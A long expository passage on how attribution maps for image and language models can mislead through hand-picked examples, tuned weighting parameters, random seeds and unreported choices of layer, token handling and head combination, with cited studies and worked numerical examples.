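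The more an attribution method's results vary from one image to the next, the more the choice of examples can affect how good it looks. Wood and colleagues measured this variation for five methods on the mineral classifier, which uses images of each grain under two kinds of polarised light. They used a version of the deletion test in which higher scores were better, and compared the scores with those from deleting regions in random order.

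Across 30 grains, no method differed clearly from random order after correction for 41 comparisons, but results varied between grains. Grad-CAM, under one kind of light, beat random order on 20 grains but not on the other 10, with differences from −0.158 to 0.398. The method with the lowest average scored 0.043 below random order but still beat it on nine grains, so an author could have filled a six-image figure with its successes.

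### What papers disclose about their examples

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, looked at four earlier papers that compared maps by eye, including those that introduced gradient-based saliency maps and Integrated Gradients. They wrote that "none of the aforementioned articles explain how these examples are selected". They pointed out that one kind of map might look better only for the class or image shown.

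For their own comparison, they drew a correctly classified test image at random. They printed two examples in the main text and put the others in an appendix. This was honest, but the evidence is weak. By the earlier calculation, one clear map from a random image shows only that at least 5 per cent of maps are clear, and two raise that minimum to 22 per cent.

Llorente and colleagues ran a deletion test rather than relying on those images. Their new maps separated pixels that should be brighter from pixels that should be darker, and looked sharper than the originals, but the researchers noted that a noisier map might still be more faithful. They ran the test on six combinations of network and dataset, and their maps of the pixels that should be brighter beat the original maps in all six.

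Some recent papers state in the caption how the images were chosen. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) compared eight methods on what they described as a random selection of ImageNet photographs. They computed most of their scores on 1,000 photographs, one from each class. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) studied systems that match brain scans to the photographs people were looking at, and showed the attribution maps of 10 random test images.

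Bok and colleagues also presented some cases separately because the standard system seemed to rely on the background in them. They said they had found no clear statistical evidence of such a pattern. Readers could then treat those cases as a possibility to investigate, while the random ten gave a fairer idea of a typical map.

Other papers do not say how they chose their examples. *Grad-ECLIP* gives no selection rule for its figures comparing nine methods, though Zhao and colleagues cite one of them as showing their method's "superior explanation ability". Their method also came out ahead in a deletion test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so the overall claim does not depend on the figures. But a reader cannot tell whether the difference visible in the figures is typical.

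### Displaying every map at once

Rao and colleagues warned that comparing individual examples was "sensitive to the choice of examples". They designed a figure, AggAtt (aggregate attribution), that includes every map in a test set. It requires a score to sort the maps by, and images whose relevant region is always in the same place.

To get both, they joined four photographs into a two-by-two grid and computed a map for the class of just one of them. The grid localisation score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on that photograph:

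*L* = (positive attribution in the target cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

If the target cell receives 6 units of positive attribution and the other three receive 2, 1 and 1, *L* is 0.6. Attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and a map confined to the target cell scores 1. Unlike a bounding-box score, *L* counts attribution to the object's surroundings as correct.

AggAtt sorts the maps for the top-left photograph in each grid from the highest score to the lowest. It divides the sorted maps into six percentile bins: 0–2, 2–5, 5–50, 50–95, 95–98 and 98–100. It then averages the maps in each bin pixel by pixel, producing six pictures that range from the attribution method's best results to its worst. With 2,000 maps, the bins would hold 40, 60, 900, 900, 60 and 40.

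The bins are narrow at the ends because Rao and colleagues found that most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of inputs but differed markedly in their best and worst cases. If all the bins were the same size, averaging over many inputs would hide a rare failure.

Averaging 900 noisy maps can produce a smooth picture that hides the noise, so Rao and colleagues also printed individual maps. They always used the map at the median position in its bin, which kept them from choosing the examples themselves.

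Occlusion, applied to the input pixels of VGG11, produced well-placed attribution in the first three bins and noisy, poorly placed attribution in the last three. The same was true of RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and credits the parts left visible when the score was high. A small selection of examples could therefore have made either method look dependable or useless, depending on which half of the bins it came from.

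Every method they examined did badly on some grids. In the worst bins, Grad-CAM often highlighted a different photograph that shared features with the target, for example when a grid contained two breeds of dog. This may not have been a mistake, because the network processed the whole grid and the second dog could have raised the score for the first dog's breed. A faithful map would then have highlighted both dogs.

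To settle such cases, Rao and colleagues built a version of the test in which only one photograph could affect each label. They passed the four photographs through the network separately and gave each its own classifier. They also put a second photograph of the target's class in the bottom-right cell, where it could not influence the output for the top-left cell.

Grad-CAM highlighted both, even in the bins with its best scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found the same fault using their partly blind network. A figure of ordinary photographs with one object each would not have revealed it, no matter how fairly the researchers sampled them. Methods that compute gradients all the way back to the pixels were nearly perfect on this test because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero.

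AggAtt has limits of its own. It works because the target is always in the top-left corner, whereas averaging maps of ordinary photographs, in which the dog could be anywhere, would produce a meaningless blur. Rao and colleagues also acknowledged that their tests could not judge whether the attribution within the target cell was correct. Sorting by *L* therefore ranks maps by where the attribution falls, and a map at the top of the ranking may still highlight the wrong part of the dog. (Rao and colleagues separately compared methods at equal layers of the network, which addresses a different source of unfairness.)

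### Random grids, complete displays and failures

With ordinary photographs, the simplest remedy is to print a random set of maps, including the unclear ones. Researchers can make the draw repeatable by publishing the seed, the number that determines what a random-number generator produces. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), a study of image classifiers, gives the seed for every random step and the order in which its program processed the labels, so that readers can draw the same images.

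A published seed lets readers confirm that a sample was randomly generated, but not how many other seeds the researcher tried. If 20 per cent of maps are clear, about one in ten random sets of six maps will contain at least three clear ones. A researcher who tries ten seeds has a 65 per cent chance of finding such a set, and can then publish the seed that produced it. This is difficult to detect afterwards, so it is better to fix the seed in advance.

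Small random grids are also imprecise. If one map out of six is clear, the true share could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to 64 per cent. The researcher with 50 photographs could inform readers better by keeping the six clear maps and changing the caption: "We drew 50 images at random, judged 10 of the maps clear, and show six of those." This takes no extra space and lets readers see that 20 per cent of the maps were judged clear. That share still depends on one person's idea of "clear", so the other 44 maps belong in an appendix.

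Showing every sample is practical for fairly large experiments. *ScoreDial* (2026), which presents a way of controlling image generators, compares five versions of its system on four visual attributes, using a fixed set of five target values and ten seeds. The main text shows images from two versions on one attribute, and the supplement shows all of the images, about 1,000 in total. Few readers will go through them all, but anyone who doubts the main figure can check it against the full set.

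Many authors include a few failures alongside their successes. These show readers how a method goes wrong, which a single average score would not. But an author who chooses failures by eye can pick mild or excusable ones, and a row of three successes and three failures doesn't show which is more common. AggAtt avoids the first problem by taking its failures from the bottom of a ranking, and the second by giving each bin's percentile range.

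Researchers can use part of this approach in an ordinary figure by scoring all the maps and printing those at fixed ranks, such as the best, the median and the worst, with their scores. Wood and colleagues similarly recommend choosing examples from the measured sample, so that readers can compare a map's appearance with its score. Their own two examples could not be used this way because neither grain was in the sample of 30. Both came from an earlier analysis, which had selected them for illustration.

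Those two grains show why the scores matter. In each case, the maps that concentrated on the labelled grain did so under the kind of light that made it stand out most from its surroundings. A method that responds to contrast would produce the same picture, though a geologist might take it as a sign that the network was examining the mineral.

### When a chosen example is legitimate

Choosing an example is reasonable when the claim is about that example. A doctor who wants to know why a model flagged one patient's scan needs the map for that scan, and a random sample of other patients' scans would not help. The map may still be unfaithful to the model, but not because of how the scan was chosen.

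One chosen case can also disprove a general claim. If someone says that Grad-CAM never highlights pixels that cannot affect the output, a single map that highlights such pixels disproves the claim, no matter how long it took to find. But that map doesn't show how often this happens, so it cannot support a claim that Grad-CAM is usually wrong. Authors can hand-pick failures of a rival method, just as they can hand-pick successes of their own.

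Chosen examples are also useful for explaining how a method works, as long as the researchers say in the caption that they chose them. Researchers can also use chosen examples to form a hypothesis, then test it on images they did not choose. Zhao and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In a few selected photographs, the map for a phrase such as "young horse" looked like the sum of the maps for "young" and "horse".

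The researchers tested the idea on 60 random photographs from a standard collection. For matching pairs of an adjective and a noun, the sum of the two words' maps had an average similarity of 0.975 to the phrase's map, out of a maximum of 1. Multiplying the maps gave only 0.787, but taking the higher of the two values at each point gave 0.962. The test therefore gave much stronger evidence against multiplication than for addition over taking the higher value. The researchers also supplied the words for each photograph, so they still had some choice even though the photographs were random.

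## Tuning a weighting parameter until the map looks best

A researcher can also improve a figure while keeping the same photographs, by trying several values of a weighting parameter in each experiment and printing the best-looking map. Readers will probably assume that map is typical of the method's output.

### Where the weight comes in

People want a map to be both accurate and easy to read, and the weighting parameter sets the balance between the two. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the qualities of explanations, describes a frequent tension between capturing a model's decision and keeping the explanation simple.

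Learned-mask methods such as Meaningful Perturbation look for the mask that minimises

(model's score for the blurred image) + λ × (area of the mask)

where the mask marks the part of the image to blur. If lambda is 0, area costs nothing and the method can blur the whole picture. If lambda is very large, no pixel is worth blurring and the mask is empty. Every informative map comes from somewhere in between. The full version has more numbers to set. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, add a penalty for ragged masks, which has its own weight and an exponent.

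Information-bottleneck methods use noise instead of blur. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mixed noise into one layer of a trained network and adjusted the amount at each position. The aim was to let through as little information as possible while the network still gave the right label. The attribution of a region is the information, in bits, that still gets through there. The method minimises

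*L* = *L*_CE + β*L*_I

where *L*_CE is the classification loss, which is low when the network gives the right label a high probability, and *L*_I is an upper estimate of the information let through. With a small beta, information is cheap and most of it passes. With a large beta, noise replaces nearly everything.

Schulz and colleagues measured this on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. *L*_I is a sum over every value in the layer, so it is usually several orders of magnitude larger than *L*_CE. They therefore expressed beta as a multiple of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of values.

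| Beta | Information let through, per value | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/*k* | 3.174 | 100% |
| 0.1/*k* | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/*k* | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10/*k* | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/*k* | 0.019 | 42.7% |

Without the bottleneck, the network labelled 76.0 per cent of the images correctly. It did better with the bottleneck because the method adjusted the noise for each image using the correct label as the target, so it could remove evidence for other labels. At 100/*k*, the method also removed evidence for the correct label. From 1000/*k* upwards, the map was uniform and the correct label's probability fell to zero.

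Schulz and colleagues say their maps guarantee that a region with zero bits was not necessary for the network's prediction. But when beta is 1000/*k*, every region has zero bits and the network no longer makes the prediction. The guarantee is only useful if the network still gives the label with the noise in place, so readers need to see the label's probability under that noise next to the map. Schulz and colleagues included it in their figure comparing values of beta.

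### A worked case with three regions

Suppose a photograph has three regions of equal size, showing a dog's head, its lead and some grass. They contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the model's score for "dog". A method chooses the set of regions with the highest total contribution after subtracting lambda for each region kept. It therefore keeps a region only if its contribution exceeds lambda.

| Lambda | Regions kept | What a viewer may conclude |
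|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Head, lead, grass | The model uses the whole scene |
| 0.2 | Head, lead | The model relies partly on the lead |
| 0.5 | Head | The model recognises the dog itself |

Each map is the correct solution for its lambda. A researcher who expects the model to recognise dogs by their heads will probably find the last map the cleanest, while one who suspects a shortcut will prefer the second. Either researcher can publish the preferred map without reporting a false number. The map then appears to confirm the same belief that led the researcher to choose that lambda.

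In this example, lambda only sets the cutoff in a fixed ranking, so no value would keep the grass and drop the head. This is because the contributions are additive, which they often aren't in a real network.

Suppose instead that the label is "bicycle" and the regions are the frame and the two wheels. The frame alone gives a score of 0.5. One wheel gives only 0.1, but both wheels give 0.9, a wheel with the frame gives 0.6, and all three regions give 1.0. With lambda at 0.2, the best choice is the two wheels, with a value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the frame and 0.4 for all three regions. With lambda at 0.45, the best choice is the frame, with a value of 0.05, compared with 0 for the two wheels. The two maps have no region in common, so a reader who saw only one would get a quite different idea of how the model recognises bicycles from a reader who saw only the other.

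Researchers also have a good reason to change lambda between experiments. Suppose another model's scores are all twice as large, so that the dog's head, lead and grass contribute 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Both models still predict the same labels, because doubling every label's score doesn't change which is highest. But a lambda of 0.5, which used to keep only the head, now keeps the lead as well. The researcher has to raise lambda to 1.0 to get the old map back.

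Using one lambda for every model is not necessarily fair, because the same value has different effects on different score scales. The researcher can correct for this without looking at any maps. A rule such as "set lambda to half the total contribution" gives 0.5 for one model and 1.0 for the other, and produces the same map for both. If a paper uses different values in different experiments, readers can reasonably ask what rule produced them and whether the researcher chose that rule before seeing the maps.

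### How researchers have set the weight

Dividing beta by *k*, as Schulz and colleagues did, is a rule of this kind, since it adjusts for the size of the layer. To find the multiple of 1/*k*, they ran a search that included seven values of beta, six learning rates, six numbers of steps, four batch sizes and three amounts of smoothing. A full grid would have 3,024 combinations. They selected settings by a score based on removing parts of the image, not by eye, and used 10/*k* for both of their networks. They also said the photographs in their gallery of maps were random, with "no cherry-picking".

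The search mattered less than its size suggests, at least near the chosen value. On ResNet-50, raising beta from 1/*k* to 10/*k* barely changed the removal test score, from 0.573 to 0.572, where higher is better. Raising it to 100/*k* lowered the score to 0.534, just below Grad-CAM's 0.536.

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to BERT, where the map scores words instead of pixels. The paper sets beta to 0.00001 for film reviews, news articles and a large collection of sentence pairs. For RTE, a much smaller collection of sentence pairs, it uses 0.0001 and puts the bottleneck one layer later.

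Jiang and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that beta should be about ten times the classification loss divided by the information loss. If that ratio was ten times higher for RTE, the rule explains the change, which could otherwise look like tuning each dataset until the maps improved. They did not list the two losses, so readers cannot check this from the paper. The range of useful values appears to be narrow. When beta was 0.000001 (a tenth of their usual setting) or lower, the bottleneck let so much through that the results resembled those from the layer's raw values.

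Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) give the most thorough account of the choice in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*. They used the image-text version of the method to explain which parts of a picture and its caption CLIP had matched. They tried 27 combinations of beta, noise variance and layer, and scored each one by removing the parts with the highest attributions, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it became. They did this with 500 image-text pairs from each of two collections, all outside their test set.

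The best beta depended on the other settings. For ordinary web images, with the noise variance at 1, the scores were as follows (higher is better).

| Layer | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.13 | 8.00 | 7.12 |
| 8 | 12.08 | 10.33 | 10.05 |
| 9 | 7.75 | 12.72 | 8.88 |

A researcher who had settled on a beta of 1 in layer 8 and then moved to layer 9 would have lost more than a third of the score. So retuning is sometimes necessary, and the need can arise from a change unrelated to the scale of the model's output.

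Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to its settings. They noted that settings with slightly lower scores sometimes produced more visually appealing maps, and they advised others to consider examples as well as metrics when choosing. That advice is sensible for catching a broken setting, but it also lets researchers choose the map that looks best when the metrics favor another.

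In Wang and colleagues' failure cases, the maps for captions about the sea and a bridge highlighted only part of the object. They thought the maps should have included all of it, but also that the model probably relied on only a few patterns in the image. They pointed out that a smaller beta would enlarge the highlighted area, but warned against extreme values.

If their guess about the model was right, the map that highlighted only part of the bridge was the informative one. Lowering beta until the whole bridge was highlighted would have made the figure look more accurate while hiding what the model was doing. Readers could not have known from the finished map that beta had been tuned this way.

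### SmoothGrad's noise level

Researchers chose settings by eye before these methods existed. The amount of noise SmoothGrad adds to its copies of the image trades detail against smoothness, much as a weighting parameter would, although SmoothGrad has no formula with two competing terms.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) chose the noise level for *SmoothGrad* by looking at maps. They explained that measuring a map's quality "remains an unsolved problem", and showed five photographs of gazelles with increasing amounts of noise. They recommended 10 to 20 per cent noise, which seemed to them to balance the sharpness of the map with the structure of the original image. They saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies of an image.

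They were candid about this, and they published maps for more than 200 images so that others could look too. The weakness is that they looked for maps that kept the structure of the photograph, which an edge detector also does. A noise level that brings out this structure may therefore look right even if the map doesn't reflect what the model computes.

The original paper also reports that the ideal noise level depended on the input. If "ideal" means "best-looking", this comes close to encouraging researchers to retune the noise for every image. A researcher who did so could cite the paper in support and, for many images, would stay within its recommended range.

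*AdaptGrad* (2024), which proposes a replacement for SmoothGrad's sampling, points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of a valid image. A white pixel, for example, can become brighter than white. According to *AdaptGrad*, this puts extra noise into almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion as high as 12.62 per cent. The problem is hard to see in a map, and the simple rule for setting the noise level did not prevent it.

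### How far the maps move

Bansal and colleagues measured how much a map changes when only a setting changes. They used a random sample of 1,735 ImageNet validation photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and versions of both trained adversarially to resist small misleading changes to the image.

The seven methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. The first two have no settings of this kind. For the others, the researchers usually started from one setting, often the default, and compared its map with those from other values:

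- For SmoothGrad, they compared 50 noisy copies with 100, 200, 500 and 800, and a noise level of 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.3.
- For occlusion, they compared a patch 29 pixels wide with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53, and a patch of 53 with 52 and 54.
- For LIME, they compared five random seeds, and 500 hidden-region samples with 1,000.
- For Meaningful Perturbation, they compared 300 steps with 10, 150 and 450, a blur radius of 10 with 5 and 30, and five random seeds.

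They used three measures of similarity. Rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, a second measure compares the directions of their edges, and structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark. The table gives SSIM for ResNet-50, where 1 means identical maps. It also gives two accuracy scores, with their spread in brackets. The spread is the standard deviation of one image's scores across the settings, averaged over all images.

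| Setting varied | SSIM | Localisation error | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.79 | 0.26 (0.11) | 0.20 (0.04) |
| Occlusion, patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.46 (0.12) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.42 (0.28) | 0.48 (0.15) |
| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.72 (0.04) |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.72 | 0.27 (0.19) | 0.62 (0.06) |

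The LIME row is the most worrying for visual inspection. No random seed is more suitable than another, yet changing it reduced the similarity to 0.56 while barely changing the insertion score. A researcher could therefore run LIME with several seeds, get different maps with about the same insertion score, and publish whichever fits the argument. Readers could not detect this selection by checking the insertion score.

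Changing the occlusion patch by one pixel left the maps looking almost the same, but the localisation error varied by 0.12. Maps that look different can also have similar scores.

A parameter setting can determine what an attribution map appears to show. One experiment used a tennis ball on a black background and applied occlusion, which hides patches of the image. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted square grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 29 pixels or less produced a blank map, because hiding a small part of the ball hardly affected the score. The right patch size depends on the size of the important object, which is part of what the map is supposed to reveal.

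For a photograph of a studio couch, the Meaningful Perturbation mask on ResNet-50 was stable at step 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. Someone watching the mask could stop at any of these steps. Bansal and colleagues disclosed that the couch was an extreme case, one of the two images with the largest difference between the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. On the adversarially trained network, the mask settled after about 10 steps.

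The adversarially trained networks generally had steadier maps. On the adversarially trained version of ResNet-50, the similarity between Meaningful Perturbation maps made with different seeds rose from 0.72 to 0.95, and the similarity between SmoothGrad maps made with different numbers of copies rose from 0.79 to 0.98. LIME and occlusion did not improve consistently on all three measures. So part of the instability comes from the model rather than the method, and a setting that has little effect on one network's maps may change another's a great deal.

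Smoothing can hide differences between models. As the number of noisy copies of the image used by SmoothGrad increased, the maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of an adversarially trained version. The two networks have ImageNet accuracies of 75.6 and 56.3 per cent, respectively. A researcher who kept adding copies because the map looked cleaner would have made the ordinary network look more like the adversarially trained one.

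### Why averages hid the problem

Researchers usually report an attribution method's average score over a dataset, but Bansal and colleagues found that these averages did not reflect how unstable the individual maps were. When the random seed changes, some images score higher and others lower, so most of the changes cancel out in the average.

With LIME on ResNet-50, one image's insertion score typically varied by 0.042 between seeds. If the images vary independently, the average over 1,735 of them varies by only

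0.042 / √1735 ≈ 0.001

A paper could report the average with three different seeds, find the same result to two decimal places and call the method stable, even though the maps themselves change from seed to seed.

A researcher who picks one seed for the whole dataset gains almost nothing, however many seeds there are to choose from. Picking the best of five seeds separately for each image would raise the average insertion score by about 1.16 standard deviations, from 0.72 to about 0.77, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Choosing each image's seed by appearance would raise the score less, or not at all, but would make every map in the figure look better.

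Averages can reveal the effect of a setting that shifts most images' scores in the same direction. In LIME, changing the number of regions moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. In Meaningful Perturbation, the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect of the seed, and the number of steps had 74 times the effect. An average is therefore a reasonable way to check the effect of settings like these, but not of a random seed.

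Bansal and colleagues left lambda at its default throughout the study, so their results show that maps are sensitive to settings in general but don't show how much changing lambda can alter them.

### Newer sweeps

A more recent experiment did vary a weight in a learned-mask objective. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adapted such a method to models that answer questions about pictures. Their formula penalizes the mask's size with a weight of 1 and its roughness with a weight of 10. It also includes a second size penalty, with a weight of 0.1, that fades during the search. The researchers used these default weights for every picture.

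They tested the fading penalty on LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, with four different weights. On one set of questions, the results were:

| Weight | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.381 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.811 |
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 0.735 |

The best rival method scored 0.401 for deletion and 0.805 for insertion. The new method beat it on both at a weight of 0.1 and lost on both by a wide margin at a weight of 1. The result therefore depended on the weight of a penalty that fades before the search ends. The parameter study did not cover the main size penalty or the roughness penalty, which affect the finished mask's appearance more directly.

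*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) presents a method for explaining why a model treats two items, such as a photograph and a caption, as similar. The method repeatedly hides random parts of the photograph and records how the distance between the items changes. Meijer and Bos first weighted each random mask by this distance, but the distances usually differed by less than 0.0001, so all the masks counted about equally. To exaggerate the differences, they then set each weight to a number *a*, about 20, raised to the power of the distance. They had to tune *a* for every example, and often too few masks were left with any real weight.

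They solved this by dropping the weights. Instead, they ranked the masks by distance and used the top and bottom 10 per cent. A ranking doesn't change when all the distances double, so they no longer had to retune when the scale of the distances changed. Using larger shares than 10 per cent made no meaningful difference to the maps.

However, another setting, the share of the picture that each mask left visible, could still change which region the maps highlighted. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", they highlighted the wheels at 1 to 10 per cent and the body of the car at 20 to 90 per cent. Meijer and Bos suggested that when only the wheels remain, the model may take them for parts of a bicycle. If so, both maps may be correct, as in the example with the frame and the wheels, because they show how the model responds to different amounts of the picture.

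Meijer and Bos used 50 per cent by default and recommended that users try a range of values. This is good advice if users report the whole range. If they report only the value they like, a user who expects the map to highlight wheels can pick a value that makes it do so.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found a similar sensitivity to settings in methods that credit a model's output to examples in its training data instead of to parts of the input. Small changes in a setting often caused large changes in the methods' scores, and the best values differed between datasets and models. For instance, a model from the fifth pass through the training data gave the best results for a small network on handwritten digits, but poor results for a larger network on photographs. The settings also affected one another, as they did in the grid of layers and betas. These results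 do not directly replicate the work on attribution maps, but they suggest that the difficulty is general.

### Fixing the area instead of weighting it

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), two of whom had helped invent learned masks, criticized the weights in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They objected that the model's score, the mask's area and its smoothness were "not commensurate", meaning they have no common unit. Different weights therefore produce different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

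They replaced the penalty on area with a fixed area. The researcher chooses a share *a* of the image, and the method finds

*m*ₐ = the smooth mask of area *a* that gives the highest score when the rest of the image is blurred

In the example with the dog, an area of one third keeps the head, and an area of two thirds keeps the head and the lead. Doubling every score doesn't change the masks, so researchers no longer have a legitimate reason to retune lambda, which they could also have used to justify retuning it by eye.

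The method still uses a lambda, as the weight on a penalty that enforces the mask's area. It sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a target of zeros followed by the right number of ones. Fong and colleagues set lambda to 300 and doubled it twice during the 1,600 steps. Because lambda only enforces the area, it just has to be large, and they expected it to have little effect on which mask the method found.

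The researcher still has to choose the area. Fong and colleagues computed masks for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image and picked the smallest that reached a threshold, which they set to the complete image's score. A small part can reach that score because blurring the rest also removes evidence against the label. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole.

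Someone could also adjust the threshold, like lambda, until the map looked right. In the dog example, a threshold of half the full score selects the head, 80 per cent selects the head and the lead, and 100 per cent selects everything. Fong and colleagues supported their own threshold by noting that it selected fairly well-localised masks in most cases, which is partly a judgement about appearance.

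Even so, a threshold is easier to check than a weight. If a paper reports that the head alone gives 60 per cent of the full score, another researcher can test that claim about the model and compare it across images and networks. A reported lambda of 0.5 means little unless the reader also knows the scale of the scores.

Fong and colleagues wrote that they had removed all tunable parameters from the optimisation problem. They did remove the weights that balance its terms, but several choices moved into the definition of the problem. The researcher decides how smooth the mask must be, whether to blur the hidden part or fade it to black, and how strongly. The researcher also chooses whether to look for a region that is enough to preserve the score or one whose removal destroys it. Sweeps by Bansal and colleagues suggest that the blur deserves attention, since a larger blur radius made Meaningful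 Perturbation's maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 more scattered and those of the adversarially trained version smoother.

Printing the masks for all six areas avoids having to choose one. In the bicycle example, the mask shows the frame at an area of one third and the two wheels at two thirds. Either mask alone would look like a complete explanation, but readers who saw both would know that the model can recognise the bicycle in two ways.

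## Unreported choices of layer, token handling and colour scale

Even if a paper reports lambda, the random seed and the blur radius, readers may be unable to reproduce its maps without knowing which layer the researcher read, how they combined the numbers in that layer, and how they turned the result into colours. Few people call these choices parameters, but each one can change the map, and the researcher can make all of them while looking at it.

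### Comparing methods at the same layer

Integrated Gradients attributes a label to the input pixels, while Grad-CAM attributes it to the last feature maps. A figure showing both therefore compares layers as well as methods. Grad-CAM's task is easier because it covers only the end of the computation, where the feature maps already respond to large, recognisable parts of objects.

Rao and colleagues separated the two effects by applying every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last layer that keeps a spatial layout. They treated the part of the network before the chosen layer as fixed preprocessing, used each method to explain the rest, and then computed the grid localisation score.

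Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did poorly at the pixels, where their positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. At the last layer, both methods localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did worse when it was moved to the pixels, where its median score on VGG11 was lower than that of an evenly spread map. So its apparent advantage over the other two methods came mostly from the layer at which people normally use it.

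Reading two methods at the same layer makes the comparison fair, but they may not be equally faithful. Plain gradients remained noisy at the last layer, RISE did poorly at every layer, and Grad-CAM still highlighted photographs that could not affect the output.

The width of a smoothing window is another setting that a researcher could choose by eye. Rao and colleagues also blurred the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients on VGG11, using images 448 pixels wide. With a window 129 pixels wide, the rank correlation between these maps' localisation scores and Grad-CAM's rose from 0.34 to 0.80. With a window of 257 pixels, the smoothed maps localised better than Grad-CAM did at its usual layer. However, the blur spread some attribution into photographs that had no influence on the output, and it gave no systematic improvement for gradient times input on ResNet-18.

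### Six places to read a vision transformer

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet-50, which contain the stacks of grids that its formula uses. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which don't have these grids. They cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. ViT-B/16, a standard version, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches. It adds one classification token, which corresponds to no part of the image, and predicts the label from that token alone.

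In each of the 12 layers, attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from the others. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A feedforward step then processes every token separately.

Anyone who applies Grad-CAM to this network must choose which numbers to treat as the grids. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified six candidates in each layer.

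| Where the method reads | What the numbers hold |
|---|---|
| Tokens after the first normalisation | Each token before this layer mixes it with others |
| Attention weights | How much each token draws on every other token |
| Output of each attention head | Tokens after one head has mixed them |
| Tokens after the second normalisation | Tokens after all the heads have mixed them |
| Output of the feedforward step | The change this step makes to each token |
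| Final output of the layer | The tokens that go on to the next layer |

The first row is a common choice, partly because a popular software library uses it. Attention mixes the tokens in every layer, so a token deep in the network may hold information from all over the image. A bright patch therefore shows that the token at that position mattered, but it is weaker evidence that the pixels there mattered.

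The researcher also has to choose whether to set Grad-CAM's weights using gradients averaged over the patch tokens or only the gradient of the classification token. The developers of CLIP-ES, a 2023 method that uses CLIP to outline objects, faced a related choice when they computed the score to be explained. According to Wall and colleagues, the developers found that averaging the patch tokens covered objects more completely, while using the classification token gave sharper but less complete maps. The choice would therefore depend on whether the researcher judged maps by sharpness or coverage.

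When a map combines several heads, the order of operations can change which patch is brighter. Suppose two heads give one patch scores of 3 and −2, and give another patch 1 and 1. If the researcher adds the scores and then sets negative totals to zero, the patches get 1 and 2. If the researcher sets negative scores to zero before adding, they get 3 and 2. Both procedures follow the general recipe of Grad-CAM.

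Wall and colleagues drew the alternative maps for one photograph of a terrier, which ViT-B/16 labelled correctly. Combining twelve layers, six places and two kinds of gradient gave 144 maps, and adding one map of raw attention weights per layer made 156. Some maps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the others. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer.

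Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank. The network predicts the label from the classification token, so changing a patch token at the end of the last layer cannot affect the output, and the patch token's gradient there is zero. A researcher who gets a blank map has a good reason to try an earlier layer, but then has eleven to choose from and will probably stop at one whose map looks right.

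### Combining attention heads by measurement

Averaging the heads avoids having to pick one, but it assumes that they are equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested this assumption on language models, where the map scores words or sentences. In one example, a model used a report of an American football game to answer a question about a player's shortest field goal. One head gave high weights to the distances of the player's three field goals, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words.

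The researchers fitted a coefficient for each head to measured effects. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed random parts of the text 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. On new examples, the weighted heads predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that need many removals for every example. Plain averaging did worse, especially on Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft.

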